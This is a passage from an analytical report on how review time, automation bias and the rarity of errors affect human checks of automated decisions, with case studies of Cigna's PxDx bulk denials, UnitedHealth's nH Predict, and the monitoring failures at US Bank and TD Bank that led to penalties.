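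Participants followed wrong advice across the line equally often with and without the countdown, 19 times in 280. Under time pressure their answers in these cases were further from the truth, by 27.8 points on average instead of 19.4, but with so few cases and such varied errors the difference could be chance. There is firmer evidence that they moved closer to the AI system's number when they had to hurry. Researchers often measure this as

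weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose one of the lender's reviewers estimates an applicant's monthly income at $4,000, the AI system estimates it at $6,000, and the reviewer settles on $5,000. The weight of advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if the reviewer had stayed at $4,000 and 1 if the reviewer had switched to $6,000. On a similar scale, Rosbach and colleagues found an average of 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it.

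Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that a countdown is an artificial pressure, since pathologists usually hurry because they have too many cases. Ten seconds is also far less than the lender's 3.5 minutes, but the task was a quick visual estimate, which pathologists often make under time pressure.

Other experiments have found conflicting effects of time limits on people's use of AI advice. In an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues (2022), summarised by Rosbach and colleagues, participants used an AI system to help them predict how well students would do. Time limits made it harder for participants to move away from the system's suggestion, though those who knew something about the subject found this easier. By contrast, *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on AI advice in emergency medicine, describes earlier work in which participants with more time were more likely to give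 up their first answer and accept the AI's.

The order of events may explain the contradiction. A reviewer who sees the machine's answer first needs time to find reasons against it, while one who has already decided needs time to take it in and reconsider. In either case, accepting more advice is good only if the advice is right.

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Swaroop and colleagues compared AI advice given before a person's own decision, advice given afterwards and a mixture that included some cases without advice. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first answered faster and about as accurately. This is a reason to show the AI system's decision straight away, at least when the system is usually right, but when errors are rare, average accuracy can be high even if reviewers miss many of them.

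A long handle time doesn't prove that a reviewer checked the AI's decision independently. In the *Raising the Stakes* (2025) experiment, participants with more at stake thought for longer than those with little at stake. They also followed wrong AI advice more often, though this difference was only a trend. Participants chose how long to take, so the result doesn't show that extra time made them more likely to follow wrong advice. They may have spent more time on the cases they found difficult and then trusted the AI because they were still unsure.

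### Too little time to gather evidence

The simplest reason hurried reviewers miss errors is that they don't get to the evidence. If the lender's AI system has misread an applicant's income, the correct figure may be on the fourth page of a bank statement. A reviewer with 3.5 minutes may never open the statement, however sceptical they are of the system.

More time can fix this problem if reviewers can get the evidence they need, but it adds nothing once they have read everything relevant. It seems to help most when a review needs a broad search. The drug patent examiners with fewer hours did worse on secondary patents, which need such a search, but did not clearly do worse on active ingredients, which they could look up with good tools. The lender might similarly find that reviewers can check a date of birth in seconds but need ten minutes for a self-employed applicant's accounts.

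### Automation bias

Automation bias can make a reviewer accept a wrong suggestion even when the evidence against it is visible. In an omission error, the reviewer overlooks a problem, such as a forged payslip, because the system didn't flag it. In a commission error, the reviewer adopts a wrong output, for example by confirming a loan refusal based on a misread income. Anchoring is a related effect in which people give too much weight to the first information they receive. Rosbach and colleagues found that participants shifted their answers towards the AI system's estimates even when this made the answers worse, although bad estimates had less effect.

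Wrong AI suggestions can lead people into mistakes even without time pressure. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on decisions about tutoring, compared people who saw an AI system's suggestions with a control group who didn't. On the questions the system got wrong, people who saw its suggestions made significantly more mistakes than the control group. When shown only the system's answer, tutors got 66% of these questions wrong and participants from an online panel about 76%. Rosbach and colleagues cite a review of medical studies, which found that wrong computer advice raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%.

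Expertise offers some protection. In the pathology experiment, people with more years in the job relied less on the AI system, as did those who had been more confident working alone. But people who felt more confident while using the system relied on it more. So a reviewer's confidence after seeing the AI's decision is poor evidence that the decision is right.

Reviewers may also rely on AI more the longer they use it. Spatola describes research in which systems that gave direct answers, instead of helping people think a problem through, led to greater reliance over time. When such a system later went wrong, its users were less able to spot even obvious errors. His article is an opinion piece and gives no figures. If he is right, reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors after a year than in their first week.

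Longer reviews can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it. A reviewer with 8 minutes has time to look for evidence against the AI's decision, but one who already trusts the system may spend that time looking for evidence that supports the decision, or finish early.

### Missing errors because they are rare

Reviewers also miss errors because nearly every case is fine. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for a target object. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner.

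About one in 21 of the lender's decisions is wrong, and a better AI system would make errors rarer. Naito argues that when errors are rarer, reviewers check less and miss a larger share of them. Suppose the system improved until only 6 decisions a day were wrong, and the catch rate at 8 minutes fell from 80% to 60% as a result. Reviewers would then let through 2.4 errors a day instead of 5.6. Applicants would still be better off, but the errors that get past reviewers would fall by a smaller proportion than the system's own errors. Searching for an object in a picture is very different from reading a loan file, so the size of the effect in lending is unknown.

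More time alone probably does little to stop reviewers from missing rare errors. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues concluded that people could see targets just as well when they were rare, but demanded more evidence before reporting one. Several attempts to change this failed, but short practice sessions with frequent targets and full feedback worked. This is one reason to put seeded test cases in a review queue.

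The patent study is also a limited guide for a lender whose reviewers rarely find mistakes. Patent examiners raised an obviousness objection to 72% of applications, so they expected to find something wrong. Reviewers who find a mistake in one of every 21 files may not use extra time as well.

### When review makes decisions worse

The lender's reviewers have so far overturned only wrong decisions, but real reviewers also overturn some right ones. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, though better than people alone. The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions. Working together tended to improve on the better of the two when people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse when the AI was better.

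Before review, 572 of the lender's 600 daily decisions are right. At 3.5 minutes a case, the 8 reviewers correct 11.2 errors. If they also wrongly overturned 2% of the good decisions, they would create 11.4 new errors, leaving the total slightly higher than before review. At 8 minutes a case, reviewers correct 22.4 errors, so they could wrongly overturn up to 3.9% of the good decisions before review stopped reducing the total. The lender should therefore measure wrongful overrides as well as the catch rate, because a high override rate can mean that reviewers are catching errors or making them.

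Vaccaro and colleagues compared people, AI and the two together, not long reviews with short ones. Their result is still a reason to ask what reviewers will do with extra minutes before paying for them. If a reviewer looks at the same figures as the AI system and is worse at interpreting them, more time may lead to more wrongful overrides. The lender has a better case for a longer review if the reviewer can get information that the system didn't have, for instance by ringing an employer.

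The later experiments don't remove this concern. The pathologists' estimates were closer to the truth with AI advice, but the advice moved them to the wrong side of the 25% line more often than to the right side. In *AI Knows Best?*, tutors resisted wrong suggestions better than the online panel when they saw only the system's answer. The two groups did not differ significantly when they also saw the system's written reasoning without highlighting. A firm therefore can't assume that experienced staff will keep their advantage whatever the screen shows them.

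### Measuring the effect of time locally

A planner can conclude that reviewers need enough time to reach the evidence, but not how many minutes they need. Even within one patent office, examiners need different amounts of time for two kinds of drug patent. The lender should therefore try several handle times in its own test with seeded cases, and separate the results for simple and difficult files. It should repeat the test after some months, because the patent examiners' work recovered within a year, while Spatola's account suggests that reviewers of AI may get worse.

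The lender's two measurements, a 40% catch rate at 3.5 minutes a case and 80% at 8, aren't enough to choose a staffing level, because the choice depends heavily on the catch rates in between. At 5 minutes a case, the lender would need 12 reviewers at work each day instead of 19 and would save $2,240 a day. If the catch rate at 5 minutes were 75%, the smaller team would miss only 1.4 more errors a day than the full team, and preventing each of those would cost $1,600. If it were 50%, the smaller team would miss 8.4 more a day, and preventing each would cost about $267.

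## Health insurance claims: Cigna's bulk denials and the laws that followed

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, a March 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. The lender's hurried reviewers, by comparison, have 3.5 minutes for a loan file. Cigna disputes the average and says that its software only matches codes and involves no AI. The staffing problem is the same whether or not the software is AI, because it can pick out claims to deny much faster than a doctor can read patients' records.

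### How PxDx works

Cigna calls the process PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". A doctor's office that bills Cigna for a test or treatment submits a code for the procedure and a code for the patient's diagnosis. Cigna's software checks whether the diagnosis is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the procedure medically necessary. If it is, the software approves the payment automatically.

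If they don't match, the software sends the claim to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Many US states require such a review before an insurer rejects a claim on medical grounds. Former employees told ProPublica that medical directors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," said one former Cigna doctor. The patient then gets a letter with the medical director's name on it. The patient can appeal, or the treating doctor can resubmit the claim with a different diagnosis code.

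One of these letters went to Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, after Cigna refused to pay for his $350 vitamin D test. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although his doctor had used the test to confirm that he had one. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

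RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* criticizes ProPublica for omitting the diagnosis codes that van Terheyden's doctor submitted. Without them, readers can't tell whether the first denial broke Cigna's coverage policy or correctly followed it based on an incomplete bill. If the bill was incomplete, a medical director would have had to open the file to notice anything wrong.

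### Why Cigna wanted cheaper denials

Alan Muney, a former chief medical officer of Cigna who helped develop PxDx, told ProPublica that many small claims had cost more to review than to pay, so Cigna paid them. In the usual process, a nurse screened a claim before a medical director reviewed it, and former executives said a denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process.

Cigna paid every claim for a test for nerve damage without review until it added the test to the PxDx list. In a 2014 presentation, the company expected this change to deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per denied claim. If an ordinary denial cost $200 to process, Cigna would have spent over $3.5 million to save that amount, so the denials made financial sense only if each review cost less than about $135.

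Cigna also estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, which would be about 15,000 appeals for 300,000 denials. If a patient pays a wrongly denied bill without appealing, Cigna has no reason to look at the claim again, so a low number of successful appeals is poor evidence that the denials were right.

Like TikTok, Cigna kept track of its reviewers' speed. Medical directors received a monthly scorecard that showed how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

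### Cigna's reply

In *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, Cigna describes PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster. The process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests. The software automatically approves 94% of the claims it checks, and PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all claims Cigna handles. Cigna calls the software simple sorting technology that is more than a decade old and uses no algorithms, artificial intelligence or machine learning.

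Cigna adds that PxDx doesn't prevent anyone from getting care, since the review takes place after treatment. It says most patients don't pay more either, because doctors in its network should not bill them for a denied service. According to Cigna, the savings go to the employers and other organisations whose health plans it runs, and its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. Cigna also compares PxDx with the checks that Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, runs on incoming bills. It says Medicare gives the treating doctor no chance to discuss such a denial with another physician, whereas Cigna's medical directors review the mismatches and are available to talk about them. According to ProPublica's earlier article, however, Medicare's automatic system blocks payment of wrongly coded claims but doesn't reject any on medical grounds.

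In a 2025 court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, Cigna's lawyers said that a medical director looks at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, and approves the denial if he or she agrees that the service was unnecessary. They said the doctor can work efficiently because the policies already reflect the medical literature.

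The 94% figure is consistent with ProPublica's count. If 300,000 denials were 6% of the claims that went through PxDx, the software checked about 5 million claims in those two months. But a high approval rate doesn't show whether the other 6% were correctly denied.

Cigna's account of PxDx's purpose is only partly convincing. Software that pays matching claims at once may well be faster than the process it replaced. But Cigna was already paying for every nerve test without review, so PxDx could hardly have sped up those payments. Cigna's lawyers cite an article in which Muney explained that PxDx let the company cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny. In the same article, Muney said that no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx claims, which contradicts Cigna's description of the medical director's role.

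In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admits using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. Computer scientists would call any fixed procedure for matching codes an algorithm. Cigna may still be right that the system doesn't learn from data, and nothing in ProPublica's article suggests that it does.

### What the 1.2-second average can show

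ProPublica attributes the average to Cigna's documents but doesn't show the calculation. It is presumably the total time doctors spent on PxDx denials divided by the number of denials, in which case 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. Cigna told the court that the average was inaccurate but did not offer another figure in the filing.

An average over batches doesn't show how long a doctor spent on any one claim. At an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, a batch of 50 takes a minute. The doctor could spend that minute reading down a list of codes, or could open one patient's file for 50 seconds and sign the other 49 denials unread in the remaining 10.

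The 1.2-second average limits how many claims could have received a careful review. If it is right, the share of claims that took at least t seconds is at most 1.2 / t, and it reaches that limit only if doctors spent no time on the others.

| Time spent on a claim | Largest possible share of claims | Largest possible number out of 300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 seconds | 12% | 36,000 |
| At least 30 seconds | 4% | 12,000 |
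| At least 2 minutes | 1% | 3,000 |
| At least 8 minutes | 0.25% | 750 |

ProPublica's counts for individual doctors support a similar conclusion and don't depend on the disputed average. According to a Cigna spreadsheet, one medical director, Cheryl Dopke, rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If she had worked 40 eight-hour days and done nothing else, she would have had 9.5 seconds for each claim. Two other doctors handled more than 80,000 and 63,000 in the same period. Former Cigna doctors said these numbers were denials, and Cigna did not respond to ProPublica's detailed questions about them.

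Neither calculation shows how many denials were wrong. If all 50 claims in a batch were for the same test and coverage depended only on the diagnosis code, a doctor could decide once and apply the answer to the whole batch. More time would change the result only if a patient's record contained something relevant that the bill left out, as van Terheyden's may have. Two former Cigna doctors complained that the claims they received lacked even basic information such as race and gender.

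Like the lender, Cigna could settle the question by having experienced staff decide a random sample of cases from scratch, using the patients' full records.

### The lawsuit against Cigna

Four months after the article appeared, Cigna members filed a proposed class action, Kisting-Leung v. Cigna, in federal court in California. The six plaintiffs in the *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) allege that their insurance documents promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and that Cigna let the software decide instead. They took the figure of 1.2 seconds from ProPublica, so the complaint isn't independent evidence for it.

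Cigna (2024) asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that three of the plaintiffs had never been subject to PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California agreed on that point in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). A Cigna medical officer had stated under oath that every PxDx denial comes with a separate letter and that these three people had received none, and the plaintiffs offered no evidence to the contrary. One of the three was Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named. Cigna had denied coverage for her ultrasounds through a different process.

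Drozd also dismissed all the plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified the terms in their plans that entitled them to payment. He gave them a chance to correct this, Courthouse News reported, but they chose not to amend the complaint again.

Drozd allowed other claims to continue. Under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans, a company that administers a plan must follow the plan's terms. Cigna argued that it had followed them because doctors used the software. Drozd held that the plan's wording did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At this stage, however, he had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations about PxDx were true, and he did not find that Cigna's doctors merely push a button.

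The two remaining plaintiffs are Samantha Dababneh, who had a vitamin D test, and Randall Rentsch, who had spinal injections for a pinched nerve. A third, Abdulhussein Abbas, left in August 2026 under the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026). Later that month, the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) reported that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that lawyers had questioned several of its witnesses. The two sides planned to question Cigna's remaining corporate representative in mid-October. They asked the judge to give the plaintiffs until 29 October 2026 to file their request to represent a wider class, and to allow further briefs until March 2027. An earlier order had set the trial for November 2027. A similar case in Connecticut, Snyder v. The Cigna Group, uses many of the same documents and witnesses.

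The court in California has yet to decide how long Cigna's doctors spent on claims or whether that was enough.

### UnitedHealth and the pressure to agree

Even when reviewers have enough time, an employer can make review ineffective by discouraging them from disagreeing with the software. A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, another large US insurer, makes such an allegation. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In November 2023, the health news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length.

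For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If managers applied the target to an average over many patients, employees had more freedom in each case but could extend one patient's stay only by shortening another's.

If a similar target required the lender's reviewers to agree with the AI system in 99% of cases, they could change at most 6 of the 600 decisions a day. Even if all 6 changes corrected errors, the reviewers would fix only 21% of the 28 errors, whether they had 3.5 minutes for each file or an hour.

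Patients and the families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota the same month STAT published its report (Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group). They allege that the company used the predictions to cut off care against the advice of patients' doctors, and that more than 90% of appealed denials were overturned. That percentage is not the program's error rate, because very few patients appealed and those who did probably had stronger cases than the rest.

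UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It says the program is a guide that helps staff tell families and care providers what help a patient may need, and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. In February 2025, a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims continue because the plaintiffs argued that their insurance contract promised decisions by clinical staff and doctors. The ruling did not decide what role the predictions had played, and the case moved on to the exchange of evidence.

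### What state laws require of the person who denies a claim

California already restricted who could deny care before these lawsuits. Section 1367.01(e) of its Health and Safety Code, which the Cigna plaintiffs rely on, lets only licensed physicians and other health professionals who are competent to judge the clinical issues in the case deny care as medically unnecessary. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, adds rules for artificial intelligence, algorithms and other software tools, so an insurer can't avoid them by arguing that its system only matches codes.

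Under SB 1120, software may not itself deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The professional who decides must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. A doctor who saw only procedure and diagnosis codes would have trouble doing that.

Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually before the insurer issues it. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. Signing denials 50 at a time would be hard to reconcile with these requirements. Colorado also has a law for health insurance, HB 26-1139, which takes effect in January 2027 and is separate from the state's general rules on automated decisions.

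Neither California's law nor Arizona's sets a minimum review time or a maximum number of cases per doctor. California does limit how long an insurer may take to decide, and the limit is 30 days for most reviews after treatment. An insurer with too few doctors therefore breaks a clear rule if it misses the deadline because of a backlog, but not if its doctors spend ten seconds on each file. To show that such a quick review broke the law, a regulator would have to prove that the doctor hadn't considered what the law requires.

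Suppose a doctor needs three minutes to read the relevant part of a record and decide. Reviewing 300,000 claims would take 15,000 hours. If each doctor has 4.4 hours a day for cases, as the lender's reviewers do, an insurer would need 86 doctors to finish in 40 working days. Ten doctors could open every file in that time, which would comply with the wording of a rule requiring individual review, but they would have only about 21 seconds for each claim.

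Muney told ProPublica that manual review would be inefficient and would require many more medical directors. It might still be affordable. If doctors cost $150 an hour for a full eight-hour shift, the team of 86 would cost about $14 per claim, well below the $135 that Cigna expected to save on each denied nerve test. The few hundred dollars that former executives quoted may mostly pay for other work, such as screening by nurses, so the comparison depends on whether the doctor already has the patient's record on the screen.

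Legislators have reasons not to set a minimum review time by law. Some denials are simple, and an insurer could meet a three-minute rule by leaving each file open for three minutes. Extra time also wouldn't remove automation bias in a doctor who sees only claims that the software has already marked as mismatches. But without a legal minimum, patients have to reconstruct the reviews from company records and witnesses. In the Cigna case they have been trying for three years, and the two sides still disagree about the average review time.

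A regulator could make a first check much more cheaply by asking each insurer how many denials each doctor signed and how many hours that doctor worked. Dividing the hours by the denials gives the longest average time the doctor could have spent on each one, as it does for Dopke's 121,000 denials. State regulators would still miss many workers' claims, because federal law largely exempts health plans that employers fund themselves from state insurance rules.

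## Bank alert review: US Bank and TD Bank

Banks in the United States must watch their customers' transactions for signs of money laundering. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, a bank that suspects a transaction of $5,000 or more generally has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. No large bank has enough staff to read every transaction, so software picks out the ones people will review. Managers at US Bank and TD Bank limited what reached investigators, whereas the Cigna dispute is about how long doctors spent on the claims that reached them.

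### How alerts create work

The software checks transactions against rules, or scenarios, such as one for cash deposits above a certain sum within a few days. When a transaction matches a rule, the software creates an alert. An investigator then decides whether the activity has an innocent explanation or needs a report.

Most alerts are false alarms. When US Bank re-examined transactions that it had failed to monitor properly, its software raised 24,179 alerts and the bank filed 2,121 reports, or about one for every 11 alerts. If investigators count as reviewers and alerts as the system's output, the reviewers overrode the system about 90% of the time. Failing to flag a criminal transaction is a more serious mistake than raising a false alarm, because no investigator gets the chance to correct it.

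Changing one setting can greatly increase the workload. TD Bank found that adding every high-risk country to its scenarios for cash machine withdrawals would raise the number of alerts by more than 250%, according to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024). If the bank hired no one, investigators would have had to spend over 70% less time on each of these alerts.

### US Bank fits its alerts to its staff

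US Bank, the fifth-largest bank in the country, began using monitoring software called SearchSpace in 2004. One of its tools, the Security Blanket, scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer. At the vendor's suggestion, the bank set the software to produce a fixed number of alerts instead of one for every score above a risk threshold. It lowered that number from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, although the bank was growing. It also ran 22 rules, which it called Queries, and limited the number of alerts from the six that produced the most. These details come from a statement of facts that its parent company, US Bancorp, agreed on with the Department of Justice in 2018.

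From at least 2009 until 2014, the bank set these limits according to how many investigators it had. It had 25 to 30 for much of that time, and 32 in 2012, when it held more than $340 billion in assets. An employee wrote in notes quoted in FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) that the number of Query alerts was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels", and called this a "risk item". In 2010, staff proposed a database that would have alerted investigators to customers named in subpoenas and other legal papers, and expected it to produce 340 alerts a month. The bank's anti-money-laundering officer replied that this was impractical until there were people to work on the alerts.

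The most extreme result came from the rules for wire transfers, which flagged over 57,000 customers in June 2013, though some may have been duplicates. Investigators reviewed fewer than 100. Even if they had spent a whole week on each of those reviews, almost all the flagged customers would still have gone unreviewed.

US Bank also blocked new Query alerts on any account that had produced one in the previous 90 days, however suspicious the new activity was. A limited review of three Queries in 2013 found that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts that deserved investigation.

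### What US Bank's tests found

The bank knew from its own tests that it was missing suspicious activity. From at least 2007, investigators reviewed small samples of activity that fell just below the alert limits. By October 2009 they had tested 47 such items and filed reports on 17. The memo with these figures gives the rate as 26%, but 17 out of 47 is 36%. In November 2011 the employee in charge of the tests told the anti-money-laundering officer that average rates over the past year had ranged from 30% to 80% for the four Queries tested. FinCEN gives an overall average of 50%, so investigators would have found something to report in about half of the cases just below the limits.

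Members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them, but the bank didn't have enough investigators. In April 2012 it stopped the tests. According to the minutes, most of the customers concerned would eventually cross the threshold anyway. In the small sample behind this claim, fewer than half did, and the analysis didn't account for how long that took. According to the statement of facts, the bank stopped the tests mainly because they kept finding suspicious activity that it lacked the resources to investigate.

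A new anti-money-laundering officer arrived in July 2012 and ordered an end to the fixed number of Security Blanket alerts. The bank replaced the fixed number with a minimum score, but set it to produce about 500 alerts a month, as before. The caps on Queries stayed until 2014.

Managers hid the caps from the bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which had repeatedly warned the bank against fitting its monitoring to the size of its staff. In early 2014 a new OCC examiner, who had once worked at the bank, found evidence that it was restricting alerts. Around the same time, a consultant sampled 68 accounts below the limits and found no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them (38%). When the bank re-examined past transactions, mostly in six-month periods, it filed 1,528 reports that the suppressed alerts had delayed, covering more than $318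 million of suspicious activity.

US Bancorp agreed in February 2018 to pay $528 million to settle criminal charges, which prosecutors deferred for two years, according to the Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*. This included a $75 million penalty from the OCC (2018). FinCEN set its penalty at $185 million but required only $70 million on top of the criminal settlement. A Federal Reserve penalty brought the total to $613 million, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018). FinCEN also imposed a $450,000 penalty on Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer.

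By the time of the settlement, US Bank had 228 people whose work included investigating alerts, about seven times as many as in 2012. If an investigator costs $150,000 a year, 200 more would have cost $150 million over five years, a quarter of the eventual penalties. But the penalties also covered other failures, including the bank's handling of a payday lender's accounts. The managers who saved money on staff also could not have known how large the penalties would be.

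### TD Bank's flat budget

TD Bank, the tenth-largest US bank, pleaded guilty in October 2024. Its Canadian parent expected every department's budget to stay the same from year to year even as revenue grew, a rule it called the "flat cost paradigm". The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024) describes how this affected monitoring between 2014 and 2023. TD spent less on its US anti-money-laundering work in 2021 than in 2018, while the US bank's profits rose by about 26%. Two executives responsible for that work praised themselves in their self-assessments for keeping to the flat budget.

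A new scenario adds alerts that someone has to review, which is a problem when the budget is fixed. Between 2017 and 2021, staff proposed six new scenarios and TD introduced none of them. Nearly all the changes it made reduced the number of alerts, and it removed at least nine scenarios. In 2011 it had switched off several scenarios that flagged large cash transactions by businesses, planning to adjust them and switch them back on. They stayed off until late 2022, and during that time two money-laundering networks moved hundreds of millions of dollars through TD.

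From January 2018 to April 2024, TD failed to monitor 92% of its transactions by number and 74% by value, or more than $18.3 trillion. Its software left out domestic electronic payments between banks, transfers between TD accounts and most cheques. Many of these payments were lower-risk, so the $18.3 trillion is not an estimate of laundered money. The Department of Justice identified three money-laundering networks that moved over $670 million through TD, and FinCEN found that the bank had failed to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions.

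A scenario can also be in place without creating any work. In 2020 TD extended two of its scenarios to Zelle, a service for payments between individuals. They flagged more than $10,000 in deposits or $9,000 in transfers within five days, but personal customers could send only $10,000 through Zelle in any 30 days, so the scenarios covered activity that could hardly happen.

TD's investigators struggled to keep up even with the alerts that remained. More than 70,000 were waiting in 2018, according to FinCEN's order. TD cleared the backlog in 2020 after hiring contractors, adding staff and paying overtime. As investigators caught up, requests to close suspicious customers' accounts piled up elsewhere. Customers whose accounts were waiting to be closed received more than $5 billion into them between 2018 and 2021. TD neither admits nor denies the facts in the order beyond those in its guilty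 plea.

TD also considered shortening reviews. When a senior executive questioned the programme's resources in 2019, the global head of anti-money-laundering responded partly by looking for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor" and reduce analysts' time. Later, TD compared its old software with a replacement that monitored far more transactions. It estimated that the replacement would require almost three times as many anti-money-laundering staff, which gives a rough idea of how much work TD had avoided through gaps in its monitoring.

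The OCC (2024) fined TD $450 million and FinCEN fined it $1.3 billion, while TD agreed to pay about $1.89 billion to the Department of Justice and $123.5 million to the Federal Reserve. The agencies counted some payments towards more than one penalty, so the total was about $3.09 billion. TD Bank Group announced that the OCC had also barred its US banks from growing beyond $434 billion in assets, their level in September 2024. Financial Services Perspectives (2024), a legal commentary, suggests that this limit may hurt TD's value more than the fines do.

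### Why handle times don't reveal the cut

Investigators at both banks may have had enough time for many of the alerts they opened. Average handle time includes only opened cases, so it doesn't change when managers keep other cases out of the queue.

Suppose the lender introduces a routing rule that ranks its 600 daily decisions by risk and sends its 8 reviewers only the top 264, the most they can check in full. The queue is empty every evening, utilisation is at the planned 80%, and reviewers catch 80% of the seeded test cases in the queue. All these figures match the plan for 19 reviewers, but 336 decisions a day take effect without a check. The lender has a record of each of these decisions, whereas a bank whose software raises no alert may have no list of the activity its investigators should have seen.

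One remedy is to divide the reviewers' time by all the cases the system handles, including those nobody reviews. For the lender's 8 reviewers, this gives 3.5 minutes per decision, whether they rush through all 600 or check 264 carefully. The lender can also insert its seeded test cases before the routing rule, to measure the rule's misses as well as the reviewers'.

Reviewing fewer decisions can still be better than rushing through all of them. Reviewers who spend 3.5 minutes on every decision find 11.2 of the 28 errors. Reviewers who check 264 decisions properly will find at least as many if the routing rule sends them at least 14 of the errors. A random selection would contain about 12, so the rule has to be only a little better than chance. US Bank's mistake was to set its cutoff according to headcount, and then to stop the tests that showed the cutoff was in the wrong place.

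Limiting the queue by leaving out monitoring scenarios also creates gaps that criminals can learn to find. A hurried investigator might notice a suspicious cash deposit one day and miss it on another, but if no scenario covers such deposits, the bank's monitoring system misses them every time. Da Ying Sze, whose network moved about $470 million through TD, tried many financial institutions and said that TD had by far the most permissive policies.

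### Sampling below the threshold

Below-threshold sampling estimates what a routing rule misses. Reviewers take a random sample of cases the rule left out, examine them as thoroughly as any others, and count how many needed action.

Suppose the lender samples 200 unflagged decisions over a month and finds that 6 of them, or 3%, needed correcting. That suggests about 10 errors a day among the 336 unflagged decisions, which leaves 18 in the queue. The reviewers would catch about 14 of those, more than the 11.2 they would catch by hurrying through everything.

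With so few errors in the sample, the estimate is uncertain. Its standard error is

√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.03 × 0.97 / 200) ≈ 0.012

where p is the share of sampled cases that needed action and n is the size of the sample. Adding and subtracting twice this figure gives a range of about 0.6% to 5.4%, but that shortcut works poorly for small counts. The Wilson interval, a standard method that handles them better, runs from 1.4% to 6.4% at 95% confidence, or from 5 to 21 missed errors a day.

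The lender can't yet be sure that limiting the queue is better than hurrying, because hurrying would be better if more than 4.2% of the unflagged decisions were wrong. If it sampled 1,200 decisions and still found that 3% were wrong, the interval would narrow to about 2.2% to 4.1%, just enough to favor limiting the queue. At 8 minutes a case, that sample would take 160 hours to review, compared with 27 hours for the sample of 200.

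To decide whether to lower a threshold, a bank should sample just below it, as US Bank did. Suspicious activity is likely to be more common there than further below, so even a small sample can be informative. US Bank filed 17 reports from 47 items. The Wilson interval for that rate is wide, from 24% to 50%, but even 24% is well above the one report for every 11 alerts (about 9%) that the bank filed after re-examining its past transactions.

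Such a sample can't show how much suspicious activity the bank misses overall. TD could have tested just below the thresholds of all its roughly 40 scenarios without learning anything about cheques that never entered the software. To find such a gap, a bank also has to take large samples of the excluded transactions. If investigators found nothing suspicious in 200 random transactions, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, which would be 219 million of the 14.6 billion transactions that TD left unmonitored.

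Reviewers shouldn't know which cases in the sample come from below the threshold, since they may search less carefully if they expect to find nothing. The bank should also decide in advance what result would make it lower the threshold and how it would staff the extra work. US Bank's tests worked well, but the managers who saw the results were unwilling to pay for more investigators.

After US Bank's settlement in February 2018, a TD executive told an oversight committee that TD, unlike US Bank, looked below each threshold for activity it should have reported. By then, TD had effectively stopped doing so. From 2018 to 2022, it tested the thresholds of only one scenario.

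### Fewer and better alerts

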